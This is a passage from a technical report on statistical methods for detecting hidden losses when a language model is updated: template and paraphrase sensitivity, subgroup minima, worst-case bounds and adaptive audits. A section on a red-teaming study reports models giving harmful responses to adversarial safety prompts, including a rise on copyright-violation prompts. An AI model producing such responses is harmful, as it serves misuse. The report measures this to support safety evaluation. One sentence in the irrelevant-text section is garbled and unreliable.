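These errors are large compared with the differences between templates. Within an MMLU subject, most models' best and worst templates differed by about 10 points on average. If template scores were spread evenly over 10 points, assigning every template the true average score would give an error of only 2.5 points. With 600 answers, a little over two single-template evaluations of an average subject, the error is 3.0 points, so the estimates provide little information about the lower tail, but they become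 useful at 1,500 answers.

At the 5th percentile, the beta mixture generally did better than the version of PromptEval without text features on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but did worse at every budget on LMentry. Tironi and colleagues point out that the mixture describes underlying success probabilities, while their test compares it with scores on a limited set of questions. If a template's success probability is .70, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The scores are therefore more spread out than the probabilities and have a lower 5th percentile.

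### Comparing two versions across templates

To study an update, an evaluator would run both versions on the same template–item pairs, apply the same estimator to each and subtract the old 5th percentile from the new one. If the claim concerns only those templates and items, the uncertainty comes from the pairs that the evaluator didn't run and the randomness of the answers. To extend the claim to similar templates, the evaluator would resample templates, keep both versions' results for each template together and refit the model each time. To extend it to other items, the evaluator would resample items too.

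PromptEval could hide the kind of loss the evaluator is looking for. When the evaluator has run only 2% of the pairs, 98% of each template's estimated score is based on predicted results. If the new version mishandles one template for a reason that the text features don't capture, the predicted score will stay close to those of similarly worded templates. A developer worried about particular templates should run them in full.

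The worst-performing template may also change between models. Maia Polo and colleagues measured how much their 15 models agreed on which templates worked best. The highest agreement in any subject was about .25 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about .2 between two models. Successive versions of one model might agree more, but an evaluator can't assume that templates keep their ranks. A fall in the 5th percentile therefore doesn't show what happened to people who use any particular template. Finding the worst template also takes many answers, because *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that prompt rankings are highly unstable on small evaluation budgets and that the top prompt often changes.

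A quantile over templates also measures something different from a quantile over items. Each template's score is an average over all the items, so it can hide losses on a few of them.

| Effect of the update | Change in mean | Change in 5th percentile over templates | 5th percentile of item changes, averaged over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under every template, 10 of 100 items lose 60 points and the other 90 gain 10 | +3 | +3 | −60 |
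| One template loses 30 points on every item and the other 19 templates gain 2 | +0.4 | −30 | +0.4 |

The update in the top row harms people who ask certain questions, however they word them, while the update in the bottom row harms anyone who uses a certain format. To detect both kinds of harm, an evaluator needs to test every item with every template, or at least a sample of combinations that can separate the effects of items from those of templates.

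### Rewording the questions themselves

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased the questions instead of the template. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems, using settings meant to make each model's answer deterministic. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings.

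Some of those differences were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", a third grade used for the factual questions. On one factual set, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% of questions correctly with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, but its grades differed on 21.8%. At most 15.9% of questions (9.1% plus 6.8%) can have been answered correctly by either method, so at least 5.9% must have changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

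Faulty paraphrases could also cause apparent losses. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, depending on the dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower for every model, strong or weak, while majority-vote accuracy fell much less in most cases. A small share of paraphrases that had lost a necessary detail could produce that pattern. The researchers report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged, but when estimating a low quantile it is still worth reading the lowest-scoring paraphrases, because faulty ones will be concentrated among them.

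### Adding irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues, whose split-sample estimates appear in the discussion of sampling noise, added nonsense text before each question without changing the question itself. They made 10,000 pseudo-words from random strings of three to eight letters and combined them into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. Eight models answered 500 questions from each of MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA. Each model answered every question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts. Reasoning was turned off or set to the lowest level available.

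They measured instability, which is the average size of the change in a question's score, whether up or down. They also measured worst-tail degradation, a tail average that gives the mean loss among the 10% of questions whose scores fell most.

Chance alone makes both measures positive, so Zhang and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate a noise floor. They resampled only the answers given without a context to create a simulated baseline and ten simulated contexts, which could differ only by chance. They calculated both measures on these samples, repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and subtracted the average of each measure from its observed value.

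In 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score moved by less than one point, but worst-tail degradation after the subtraction ranged from 3.3 to 22.7 points. In one case, GPT-5.4 got 20 for 22/2 + 9 without the nonsense text and 19 with it.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA is the clearest case of a rising average with large losses. Adding nonsense raised its average by 8.5 points, from 57.2% to 65.7%, but the worst-affected tenth of questions, only 19 in total, lost 21.5 points after the noise correction. Before the correction, their average loss was 34.0 points, so the other 171 questions must have gained an average of 13.2.

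The corrected figure of 21.5 is probably too low. The split-sample estimate, which on average can't exceed the true loss of the worst tenth, is 27.3 (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 38.3). The noise floor, 12.4 points here, assumes that no question changed and that chance alone determines which questions look worst. When some questions really do lose a lot, they make up much of the worst tenth, and chance adds less to the measured loss.

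In the earlier example, where ten items in a hundred fell from .70 to .40, the unsplit estimate was about 36 points and the noise floor would be about 25, so subtraction would leave only about 11 points of a true 30-point loss. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the split-sample figure was higher than the noise-corrected one in 31 of the 32 combinations. They describe the subtraction as a noise-floor correction, not an unbiased estimate.

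### How deep the losses go and where the cut-off lies

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss across the worst tenth of questions, while the 10th percentile of the changes is the cut-off where that tenth begins, so the two can differ widely. Suppose that, of the 19 worst questions out of 190, six go from always right to always wrong and 13 lose 5 points each. Worst-tail degradation is then 35 points, but the 10th percentile is a loss of only 5. If all 19 lose 35 points, both are losses of 35 points. *SHARP* prefers worst-tail degradation for comparing models on safety because it reflects how large the losses are beyond the cut-off.

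So the Gemini result doesn't show that a quantile regression on the changes would have found a large fall at τ = .10. The tail average is the better measure when a few severe failures matter most, but a handful of faulty questions can dominate it. The quantile is less affected by how extreme the results on those questions are.

### Which questions lose, and in which versions

The questions whose scores fell most differed almost completely from model to model. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' score changes was 0.00. On MMLU-Pro, the worst tenths of any two models shared about 8 of 50 questions, compared with 5 expected by chance. Noise doesn't explain this lack of agreement, because a model's score changes on MMLU-Pro, measured separately on two halves of its answers, had an average correlation of 0.73. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a true correlation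 of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

No pair of models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, stood out as an exception. A list of questions where the old version is fragile is therefore unlikely to help with the new one. Even for the same model, the affected questions depend on the added text. GPT-5.4's changes with 10 tokens of nonsense correlated at .59 with its changes at 100 tokens but at only .08 with those at 10,000, although sampling noise lowers both figures.

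A model's uncertainty about a question only weakly predicted how much its score on that question would change. The correlation was .66 when Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty and the size of the change from the same answers, but .21 when they used separate answers for each. Neither uncertainty nor the question's ambiguity predicted whether the score would rise or fall.

The researchers ran the same experiment on several related models, so some versions can be compared. The first four rows below use repeated answers with the noise floor subtracted. The last two use 500 questions from the original MMLU, with contexts of 1,000 tokens. For these two rows, the researchers read the probability of the correct option directly from the model, so there is no sampling noise to subtract.

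| Old and new version | Benchmark | Average without added text | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2 → 80.2 | 26.2 → 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | GPQA | 63.1 → 63.8 | 21.7 → 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.5 → 12.9 | 18.8 → 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | SimpleQA | 31.0 → 50.0 | 7.4 → 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before and after post-training | MMLU | 72.5 → 73.8 | 13.7 → 21.3 |
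| Gemma 4 12B, before and after post-training | MMLU | 58.5 → 78.5 | 24.5 → 40.7 |

GPT-5.5 was less sensitive than GPT-5.4 on three benchmarks. On SimpleQA, its average rose by 19 points and its worst-tail degradation also rose slightly, but the confidence intervals for the two versions' uncorrected losses overlap. GPT-5.4's accuracy also had less room to fall there, because it answered only 31% correctly to begin with.

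Post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant, raised both the average and the worst-tail degradation in the Qwen and Gemma models. Part of the rise may reflect more confident answers, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option loses more points when it switches to another than a model that spreads its probability across options. The losses also moved to different questions, since the changes in the two Gemma versions correlated at only .01.

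Zhang and colleagues followed OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, through its whole training. Sensitivity to the nonsense emerged during pretraining as the model improved. It rose sharply early in midtraining, then settled at a lower level while performance kept improving. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, barely changed the average but made the model much more sensitive. Direct preference optimization, the next stage, which trains the model to favour preferred responses, increased both the average and the sensitivity. Results also varied with the midtraining data. Starting from the same checkpoint, a mixture centred on question answering gave a worst-tail degradation of 20.0 points and an average of 44.9%, while one centred on mathematics and code gave 16.1 points and 43.1%. These results come from single training runs, so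 another run might behave differently.

Reasoning reduced the losses on MMLU-Pro but did not eliminate them. A low level of reasoning sharply cut GPT-5.4's losses, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Raising GPT-5.4's or GPT-5.5's reasoning from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. The main results therefore overstate the risk for customers who leave reasoning on.

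### Whose prompts the templates represent

A quantile over templates, like a quantile over items, depends on which ones the researchers include. Suppose four of 100 templates use a format that lowers the model's score by 20 points, and the other 96 all give the same score. The 5th percentile equals the score on those 96. If a fifth template with the bad format replaces one of them, the 5th percentile drops by 20 points, although the model hasn't changed and the mean falls by only 0.2 points.

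Researchers build template sets without matching these proportions to real use. For MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues started from a basic template and used a program to vary its separators, spaces and other formatting. For a separate test of a model that grades other models, they had ChatGPT write 10,000 variants and deleted similar ones until 100 remained. These deletions give unusual wordings more weight than they had in ChatGPT's output or would have among users. The researchers acknowledge that the main difficulty is now choosing the set of templates rather than a single prompt.

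Faghih and colleagues argue that their paraphrases give a lower bound on real variation because users' wording is broader and messier. That is plausible for the range of wordings, but a low quantile depends on how often the harmful ones occur, which their argument doesn't establish. If most users type the common form of a question, the 5th percentile of performance could be higher across users than across carefully varied paraphrases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining a tail in terms of the model, the performance measure and a stated distribution of prompts.

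Real prompts would be a better basis, but they don't form one fixed population either. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million requests from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They compared groups of prompts with MAUVE, a similarity score that is near 0 when texts are very different. The score averaged .54 between earlier and later prompts and .05 between prompts from different regions. A template set drawn from one region's logs could misrepresent prompts from another, and any set will become less representative over time.

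Prompt templates that have already been tuned cause a further bias. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish evaluation over a set of prompts fixed in advance from evaluation after a search for the best one. The prompt that wins a search scores well partly because of luck on the items used to find it. A customer who chose a prompt because it did well with the old version will therefore tend to see scores on those items fall after any update, even a harmless one. Testing both versions on fresh items removes this bias. The prompt may still suit the old version better, but that is a real drawback of migrating.

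Results for a named set of templates can be useful even if the set doesn't represent a larger population. If an evaluator publishes the 100 templates and finds that the 5th percentile fell from .62 to .55 on the same items, that result holds for the set, within estimation error, and other evaluators can repeat the comparison on the next version. A 30-point loss on a single template also shows that such a failure exists, and a developer can fix it without knowing how many users it affects.

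The claim is stronger if a company sends all its requests through those templates, because it can then use its logs to weight each template correctly. The text that fills the templates still varies, however.

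## Studies of subgroups and how the groups are drawn

An evaluator who wants to know which users an update hurt usually compares the two versions' average scores in each language, subject or identity category. A quantile analysis can use the same averages as its units to test whether the lowest-scoring groups got worse. This takes fewer answers than an item-level analysis, because a group's average is unbiased even with one answer per item. But an evaluation set rarely has more than a few dozen groups, and someone has to define their boundaries.

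### The lowest decile of ten groups

With ten equally weighted groups, any value between the lowest and second-lowest scores minimises the check loss for the 10th percentile. By default, R and NumPy return the value nine-tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second-lowest, which gives the worst group only a tenth of the weight. It is clearer to name the lowest group and report its score.

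The usual standard error doesn't work either, because the normal approximation at τ = .10 would need at least 150 to 200 groups by the rule of thumb for extreme quantiles given earlier. Evaluators therefore normally treat the groups as fixed and measure only the uncertainty from the items within them.

The quantile also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose an update lowers a model's Swahili score from .60 to .50 and raises its score in nine other languages from .80 to .84, so the average over languages rises from .78 to .81. In the first row of the table, the 10th percentile is the lowest score.

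| Grouping | Old 10th percentile | New 10th percentile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten languages, equal weight | .60 | .50 | −.10 |
| Swahili merged with another language of equal size | .70 | .67 | −.03 |
| Each of the other nine languages split into two dialects | .80 | .84 | +.04 |
| Ten languages weighted by requests, with Swahili at 2% | .80 | .84 | +.04 |

Some benchmarks summarise results with a score that doesn't depend on a single group. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of 23 reasoning tasks, uses an adjusted harmonic mean, which penalises a model for doing much worse on some tasks than on others. In the Swahili example, an ordinary harmonic mean would still rise from .774 to .787, but it would fall to .757 if Swahili dropped to .40. A harmonic mean gives more weight to weak groups, but a large enough gain elsewhere still offsets their losses.

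An item-level regression with group labels instead estimates the change in the 10th percentile of items within each group. Group averages would miss the 10-point fall among Portuguese items in the earlier bilingual example, just as subgroup means missed most of the pattern in Jobs First. But the regression needs repeated answers and far more items per group.

Noise lowers the minimum of several group averages, just as it lowers a low quantile of item scores. If ten groups of 200 items all have a true score of .80, the lowest observed score will average about .756 with one answer per item. A new version that raised every group to the same true score would still appear to have one weak group.

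### Changing the prompt and watching the worst group

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much these effects matter when developers tune prompts. A prompt optimizer is software that writes many candidate instructions, tests them on labelled data and keeps the best. Researchers who want a prompt that works for everyone often judge it by its worst-group gain, which is the lowest group score under the new prompt minus the lowest under the original.

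Marchenko and Somov tested prompts from several optimizers, along with eleven one-line edits that only made the original instruction stricter or more lenient. They ran every prompt on one model, Gemma 3 12B. The model had to decide whether comments were toxic on two benchmarks, and whether one sentence contradicted another on MultiNLI. They scored each group by balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on examples of each label, such as toxic and non-toxic. Within each benchmark, all the groups had the same number of examples per label before a few unreadable answers were removed.

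They used a paired bootstrap to estimate how large a gain chance would produce. They resampled the examples 4,000 times within each group and label, using the same resampled examples for every prompt. They then subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gains, which simulates a prompt that is no better than the original. The largest simulated gain in each resample is what the best prompt in the pool would achieve by luck.

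| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 identities mentioned | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain (points) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 95th percentile of best gain by chance | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | .74 | .014 | .13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 would gain on average by chance. The prompts changed the model's answers, mostly by making it more or less likely to call a comment toxic, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test. The lowest-scoring group was also unstable. Under the original prompt, comments mentioning white people scored lowest, but they came last in only 44% of resamples.

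### When a different group becomes the lowest

On multilingual toxicity, the worst-group gain understated what one prompt did for the language that started lowest.

| Language | Original prompt | New prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | .721 | .782 | +.061 |
| German | .777 | .745 | −.032 |
| Arabic | .799 | .791 | −.008 |
| Hindi | .819 | .857 | +.038 |
| English | .921 | .939 | +.018 |
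| Russian | .972 | .960 | −.012 |
| Average | .835 | .846 | +.011 |
| Lowest language | .721 | .745 | +.024 |

Amharic gained 6.1 points, a significant improvement, but the lowest score rose by only 2.4 because German replaced it at the bottom. The worst-group gain can't exceed the gain of the group that was originally worst, because the new minimum can't be higher than that group's new score.

In the same results, the average and the lowest score both rose, but German fell by 3.2 points. The evidence for the German loss is weak, since its 95% interval runs from −6.2 to −0.2 and it isn't significant after correcting for tests of six languages. If the loss is real, a quantile analysis of the six scores would miss it at the low end, for the same reason that item quantiles miss losses when items swap ranks.

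The changes are larger when each language's comments are also split by their correct label, toxic or harmless. In Amharic, the share of toxic comments the model caught rose from 60% to 85%, but the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged also rose, from 16% to 29%. In German, the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 80% to 69%. The change improved the Amharic score but harmed people whose harmless Amharic comments are now removed. Balanced accuracy counts the two kinds of error equally, though the people affected might weigh them differently.

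### Ten random groups

Dividing a test into more groups also makes real changes harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov kept the same MultiNLI examples and answers but divided them at random into groups of equal size. Of the 22 optimizer prompts, 17 had significant gains with no division, but when the examples were repeatedly divided into ten random groups, the median number of prompts with a significant worst-group gain was zero.

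The prompts' average effect stayed the same size, but each group had a tenth of the examples, so the confidence intervals became about three times (√10) as wide. On CivilComments, no prompt had a significant gain on the undivided test set, and dividing it into random groups didn't produce one.

Real groupings showed a similar pattern. Across all 33 MultiNLI prompts, there were 15 significant gains on the undivided test, nine when it was split into speech and writing, and two when it was split into ten genres. Finding no significant change in any group is therefore weak evidence of no change when an evaluator has split a modest test into many groups. Comparing the result with that from the same number of random groups of the same sizes shows how much of it comes from the division alone.

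Averaging the lowest quarter of the groups gave somewhat more consistent results than taking the minimum. Marchenko and Somov split each test into halves and counted how often a difference found in one half had the same sign in the other. On CivilComments, the signs matched 60% of the time for the minimum, 69% for the lowest quarter and 89% for the average over all groups. Smoother measures such as the lowest-quarter average are more consistent largely because they rank prompts in nearly the same order as the overall average, so they also focus less on weak groups.

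### What carries over to model updates

These experiments changed the prompt and kept the model, so they don't measure how often model updates harm a group. But the same statistical problems arise when comparing model versions. The lowest-scoring group can change between versions, the lowest of several noisy scores is on average below the true minimum, and splitting the same test set into more groups widens the intervals.

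The chance baseline of 2.7 points doesn't apply directly here, because it is for the best of 36 prompts. A developer choosing between several release candidates has a similar pool, but an evaluator comparing one new version with one old one does not. Searching for the group that lost most creates the same problem in reverse. If ten groups are unchanged and each measured change has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest apparent fall will average 3.1 points. The centred bootstrap can also estimate this baseline, but it must use the two versions' own answers. Marchenko and Somov found wider intervals for prompts that changed more answers, and a baseline calculated from the mild one-line edits was too low for the optimizers' prompts.

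They also tested whether group gains hold when the model changes, which matters to customers who keep a tuned prompt when they switch models. Four prompts had significantly improved the group that started lowest, but none of those gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. One prompt gained 3.2 points on MultiNLI's worst genre with Gemma but lost 3.4 points on that genre with each of the other two models. Successive versions from one developer may be more alike than these three models, so this experiment doesn't show how often such gains would disappear in an ordinary update.

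### A compressed model loses on different questions

In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself by storing its numbers at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision. They used 2,000 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Half are ambiguous, meaning the text gives too little evidence to single out a person, and the other half supply the missing evidence. The figures are changes in accuracy, in points.

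| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.5 | −9.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | −4.2 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | −7.1 | +0.3 | −14.4 |

The same compression hurt the two Qwen models mainly on ambiguous questions and Gemma only on unambiguous ones. This would happen if compression made the Qwen models more likely to guess and Gemma more likely to answer that it can't tell. The 95% intervals for the three largest drops are all far from zero, and El Kady and colleagues calculated them by resampling 250 sets of related questions rather than 1,000 individual questions.

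Grouping BBQ's questions by ambiguity shows that virtually all of Gemma's loss was on half of them. Grouping them by identity would have suggested a general decline, because Gemma lost between 4.4 and 12.8 points in each of the eleven demographic categories.

The study shows that an average can hide which categories lost accuracy, but it contains no case of a 4-bit model whose average rose while a category fell. Average accuracy dropped in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Gemma on BBQ-V, a version of the test with images, where average accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.7% and none of the nine categories fell.

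### Percentiles over sub-tasks in reasoning models

*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to a quantile analysis of groups. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared models trained to reason step by step with the models they were built from, on 30 sub-tasks covering truthfulness, safety and efficiency. To check their averages, they reported changes in several percentiles of the sub-task scores, where negative numbers mean the reasoning models did worse.

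| Area | Sub-tasks | Mean | Worst sub-task | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 9 | −3.8 | −9.6 | −6.4 | −4.9 | −3.1 |
| Safety | 10 | −2.9 | −11.3 | −7.0 | −4.2 | −2.1 |
| Efficiency | 11 | −4.5 | −18.7 | −10.2 | −6.8 | −3.9 |

The mean fell in all three areas and the low end fell further, so these results don't show a loss hidden behind an average gain. With 9 to 11 sub-tasks, the 10th percentile depends on the lowest one or two. Some sub-tasks are also small. One in the efficiency area has 21 items, so a single item changes its score by almost 5 points.

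There is another reason to be cautious about the sizes in the table. Chen and colleagues publish the differences in overall scores for the twelve pairs of models, and these average −0.8 for truthfulness, −4.9 for safety and −14.7 for efficiency. These averages match the table in direction but not in size.

One of the pairs combines a better average with a large loss in one category. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 57.7% of the adversarial safety prompts, and the reasoning model built from it did so for 54.5%. But on copyright violations, the rate rose from 60% (21 of 35 prompts) to 94% (33 of 35). The p-value for this difference is about .001 if the two sets of answers are independent. However, this case was picked out from 11 pairs of models and five categories of harm, and multiplying the p-value by those 55 comparisons gives about .07. The result is a reason to test that category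 again with new prompts, but it does not yet establish a loss.

### Overlapping, missing and after-the-fact groups

Groups in real data overlap. For example, a comment can mention both a religion and a race. Counting it under each makes the two groups' scores move together, so ten overlapping groups provide less information than ten separate ones. Marchenko and Somov avoided this by assigning each comment to the first identity on a list of eight that it mentioned, so the group of any comment that mentions more than one depends on the list's order. El Kady and colleagues kept overlapping demographic groups but treated the results as exploratory.

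Averages for separate labels can also hide a loss at their intersection. Suppose a set has equal numbers of short and long prompts in Portuguese and English, all with a score of .70. An update lowers the score on long Portuguese prompts to .60 and raises it on the other three kinds to .82. The averages for Portuguese, English, short and long prompts all go up. Testing every combination of labels would reveal this loss, but ten yes-or-no labels produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain few or no items.

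The relevant label often doesn't exist. A benchmark may record which identity a comment mentions but not the identity of its author, and these define different groups of people.

An evaluator can also find items with bad results and then describe what they have in common. Testing that group on the same items exaggerates its loss. If 1,000 candidate groups had no real change and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest apparent fall would average about 6.5 points. Repeating the same items removes the luck in the models' answers, but the pattern may still hold only for those items. A claim about similar prompts therefore needs new items that match the description.

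### Choosing the groups in advance

An evaluator can avoid the search by naming the groups before seeing any results. Chen and colleagues had experts choose three high-risk or representative sub-tasks in each area without looking at the models' scores. Scores on those sub-tasks fell by 5.7 points for truthfulness, 6.1 for safety and 9.5 for efficiency, again more than the mean. Marchenko and Somov named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting data, so hindsight explains little of its 6.1-point gain.

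Naming a few groups also leaves more items for each test and fewer tests to correct for. It is the best approach when a law, a contract or a clinic's patients already determine whose score matters. But it misses losses in groups that nobody thought to name. The compression results for the Qwen models would have misled an evaluator who relied on them to check Gemma only on ambiguous questions. In Cacioli's comparison of model versions, Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. Past losses are therefore a poor basis for choosing groups, and it is better to choose them by who would be harmed.

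### A bound on every group above a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a worst-case loss without listing groups. An evaluator chooses a minimum share α of the population and the attributes Z that may define a group. Let μ(Z) be the expected loss for inputs with attributes Z. The worst-case loss is the highest average of μ(Z) over any subpopulation that makes up at least α of the whole.

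There are infinitely many such subpopulations, but the worst one containing 20% of the inputs is the 20% with the highest expected loss. The worst-case loss is therefore the tail average of μ(Z), meaning its average over the worst fraction α.

In the 100-item example, the average of the worst fifth of scores fell from .35 to .20, so no group of 20 or more items, however it is defined, can average less than .20 under the new version. The worst fifth of the paired changes averages −.15, so no such group can have lost more than 15 points on average. If the 20 Portuguese items are exactly blocks 1 and 2, they reach both limits.

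Li and colleagues also fix the worst acceptable result and find the smallest α that meets it. If the minimum acceptable average is .40, the old version meets it for all groups of 30% or more, but the new version does so only for groups of about 38% or more.

The choice of attributes determines how conservative the bound is. If Z identifies each item, the bound covers every possible group, including sets of unrelated hard items. If Z is only the language, the bound covers only groups that differ in their mix of languages. In the earlier bilingual set, both languages improved on average, so a bound based on language shows no loss, even though the worst 20% of item-level changes average −.10.

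With coarser attributes, the method can work with one answer per item. Li and colleagues train a model on half of the data to predict loss from Z. On the other half, they average the predicted loss over the worst fraction of inputs and correct for prediction errors on those inputs. This assumes the observations are independent draws from one population. If Z identifies each item, the evaluator has nothing to pool and again needs repeated answers. The unsplit tail average then tends to be too pessimistic, which is the safer direction for a bound.

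Li and colleagues tried the method on four satellite-image classifiers, all about 60% accurate on pictures taken up to 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT did better on the worst subpopulations. On pictures from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT had the highest accuracy, with 56% overall and 38% in Africa, the region where every model was least accurate. The other three had 51% to 53% overall and 31% to 33% in Africa. Choosing by the tail average instead of the average loss would have led to the more accurate model here, though this is one comparison of four models and not of successive versions.

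A good bound is reassuring, but a bad one is hard to interpret because the set of badly affected items it reveals may not correspond to any group of people.

### Audits that search for the weak group

Evaluators often choose their next test case after seeing the last result, and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary p-values aren't valid under those conditions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that remains valid. Its null hypothesis is that every subgroup containing at least a given share of inputs, such as 5%, scores at or above a threshold.

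The test works like a series of bets against that hypothesis. Suppose the threshold is .83 and the auditor bets that the chosen group scores .63. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by .37/.17, or 2.18, after each wrong answer and by .63/.83, or .76, after each right one. On average, the stake stays the same if the group scores exactly .83 and shrinks if it scores higher. So if the group scores at least .83, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the auditor picks the cases and whenever the audit stops. Six wrong answers out of the first ten would raise the stake to 35, enough to reject the null hypothesis.

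Zhou and colleagues automated the search with a program that predicts scores from the text of each case and concentrates on cases likely to fail. In one experiment, a language model extracted 28 categories of information, such as housing stability, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The program wasn't given the categories, yet it sampled the less accurate ones more often, with a rank correlation of −.84 between sampling frequency and accuracy. In simulations based on science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 answers to reject.

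Passing such an audit is weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only in the long run, and only if the auditor would eventually find any weak group that exists. In their simulations, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a weak group.

The hypothesis covers every possible subgroup of 5%, including the 5% of inputs on which the model does worst, so it is a statement about a tail average, like the bound above. A model that always fails on some scattered 5% of inputs violates it even if those inputs have nothing in common, so failing the test can also mean less than it seems to. The weak inputs that an auditor finds are more useful than the rejection itself, because a program can find only those that it can predict from their text.

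The published test concerns the level of one system's scores, not a change between versions. An evaluator could adapt it by giving both versions each chosen item and betting on the items where exactly one is right. If no subgroup got worse, the new version is at most as likely to lose such an item as to win it. Multiplying the stake by 1.4 after each loss and by 0.6 after each win would keep the 5% guarantee, and nine losses in a row would be enough to reject that assumption. This audit would suit an update that damages a recognisable kind of request. It would detect scattered losses poorly, and several of the experiments described earlier suggest that wording and the old version's confidence often predict poorly which items a new version will lose.

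## Observations from leaderboards, training runs and released products

None of the studies of model updates described so far regresses quantiles of item scores on model version. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, applying quantile regression to leaderboard scores. It compares whole models and estimates the top of the distribution, so it can't show whether an update harmed some items. But its check of a fitted quantile against later data would also work for updates.

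### Quantile regression on a leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues asked what benchmark score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of computing. They used about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. They also tested about 2,400 models themselves, including releases up to March 2026. Each observation pairs a post-trained model's score on one of six benchmarks with the number of arithmetic operations used to pretrain its base model.

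Models with the same pretraining can score very differently, so they estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of computing instead of the mean. They treat this as the score a developer can attain with good post-training. Their curve is a sigmoid, which rises and then levels off:

q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + exp(−(a + bz))),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations and b can't be negative. They fitted it at τ = .98 with a smoothed version of the check loss,

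(1/κ) log(1 + exp(κu)) + (τ − 1)u,

where u is a model's score minus the curve and κ = 50. A few points or more from the curve, this is almost the same as the ordinary check loss. Near the curve it replaces the sharp corner with a bend, which makes the minimum easier for a computer to find.

The smoothing also moves extreme quantiles outwards. If every model at a given compute level scored .70, minimizing the loss with these settings would give an estimate of about .78. At τ = .10, the estimate would be about .66. An evaluator using this method to detect a 5-point fall would need a much larger κ. At κ = 500, the shift at the 10th percentile is under half a point.

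To see whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and counted how many of the next period's models scored at or below it. This share, called the coverage, should be 98%. It stayed within 2 points of that on four benchmarks. Too many later models beat the earliest curve on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

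Coverage alone is a weak test at such a high quantile. A curve drawn above every model's score would have 100% coverage, an error of only 2 points, while the sigmoid's average error on later models was 2.2 points. The check loss is more informative because it also penalises a curve for being too high. On later models it averaged .0049 for the sigmoid and .0062 for a flat line that ignored compute, so compute helped predict the upper end of the scores.

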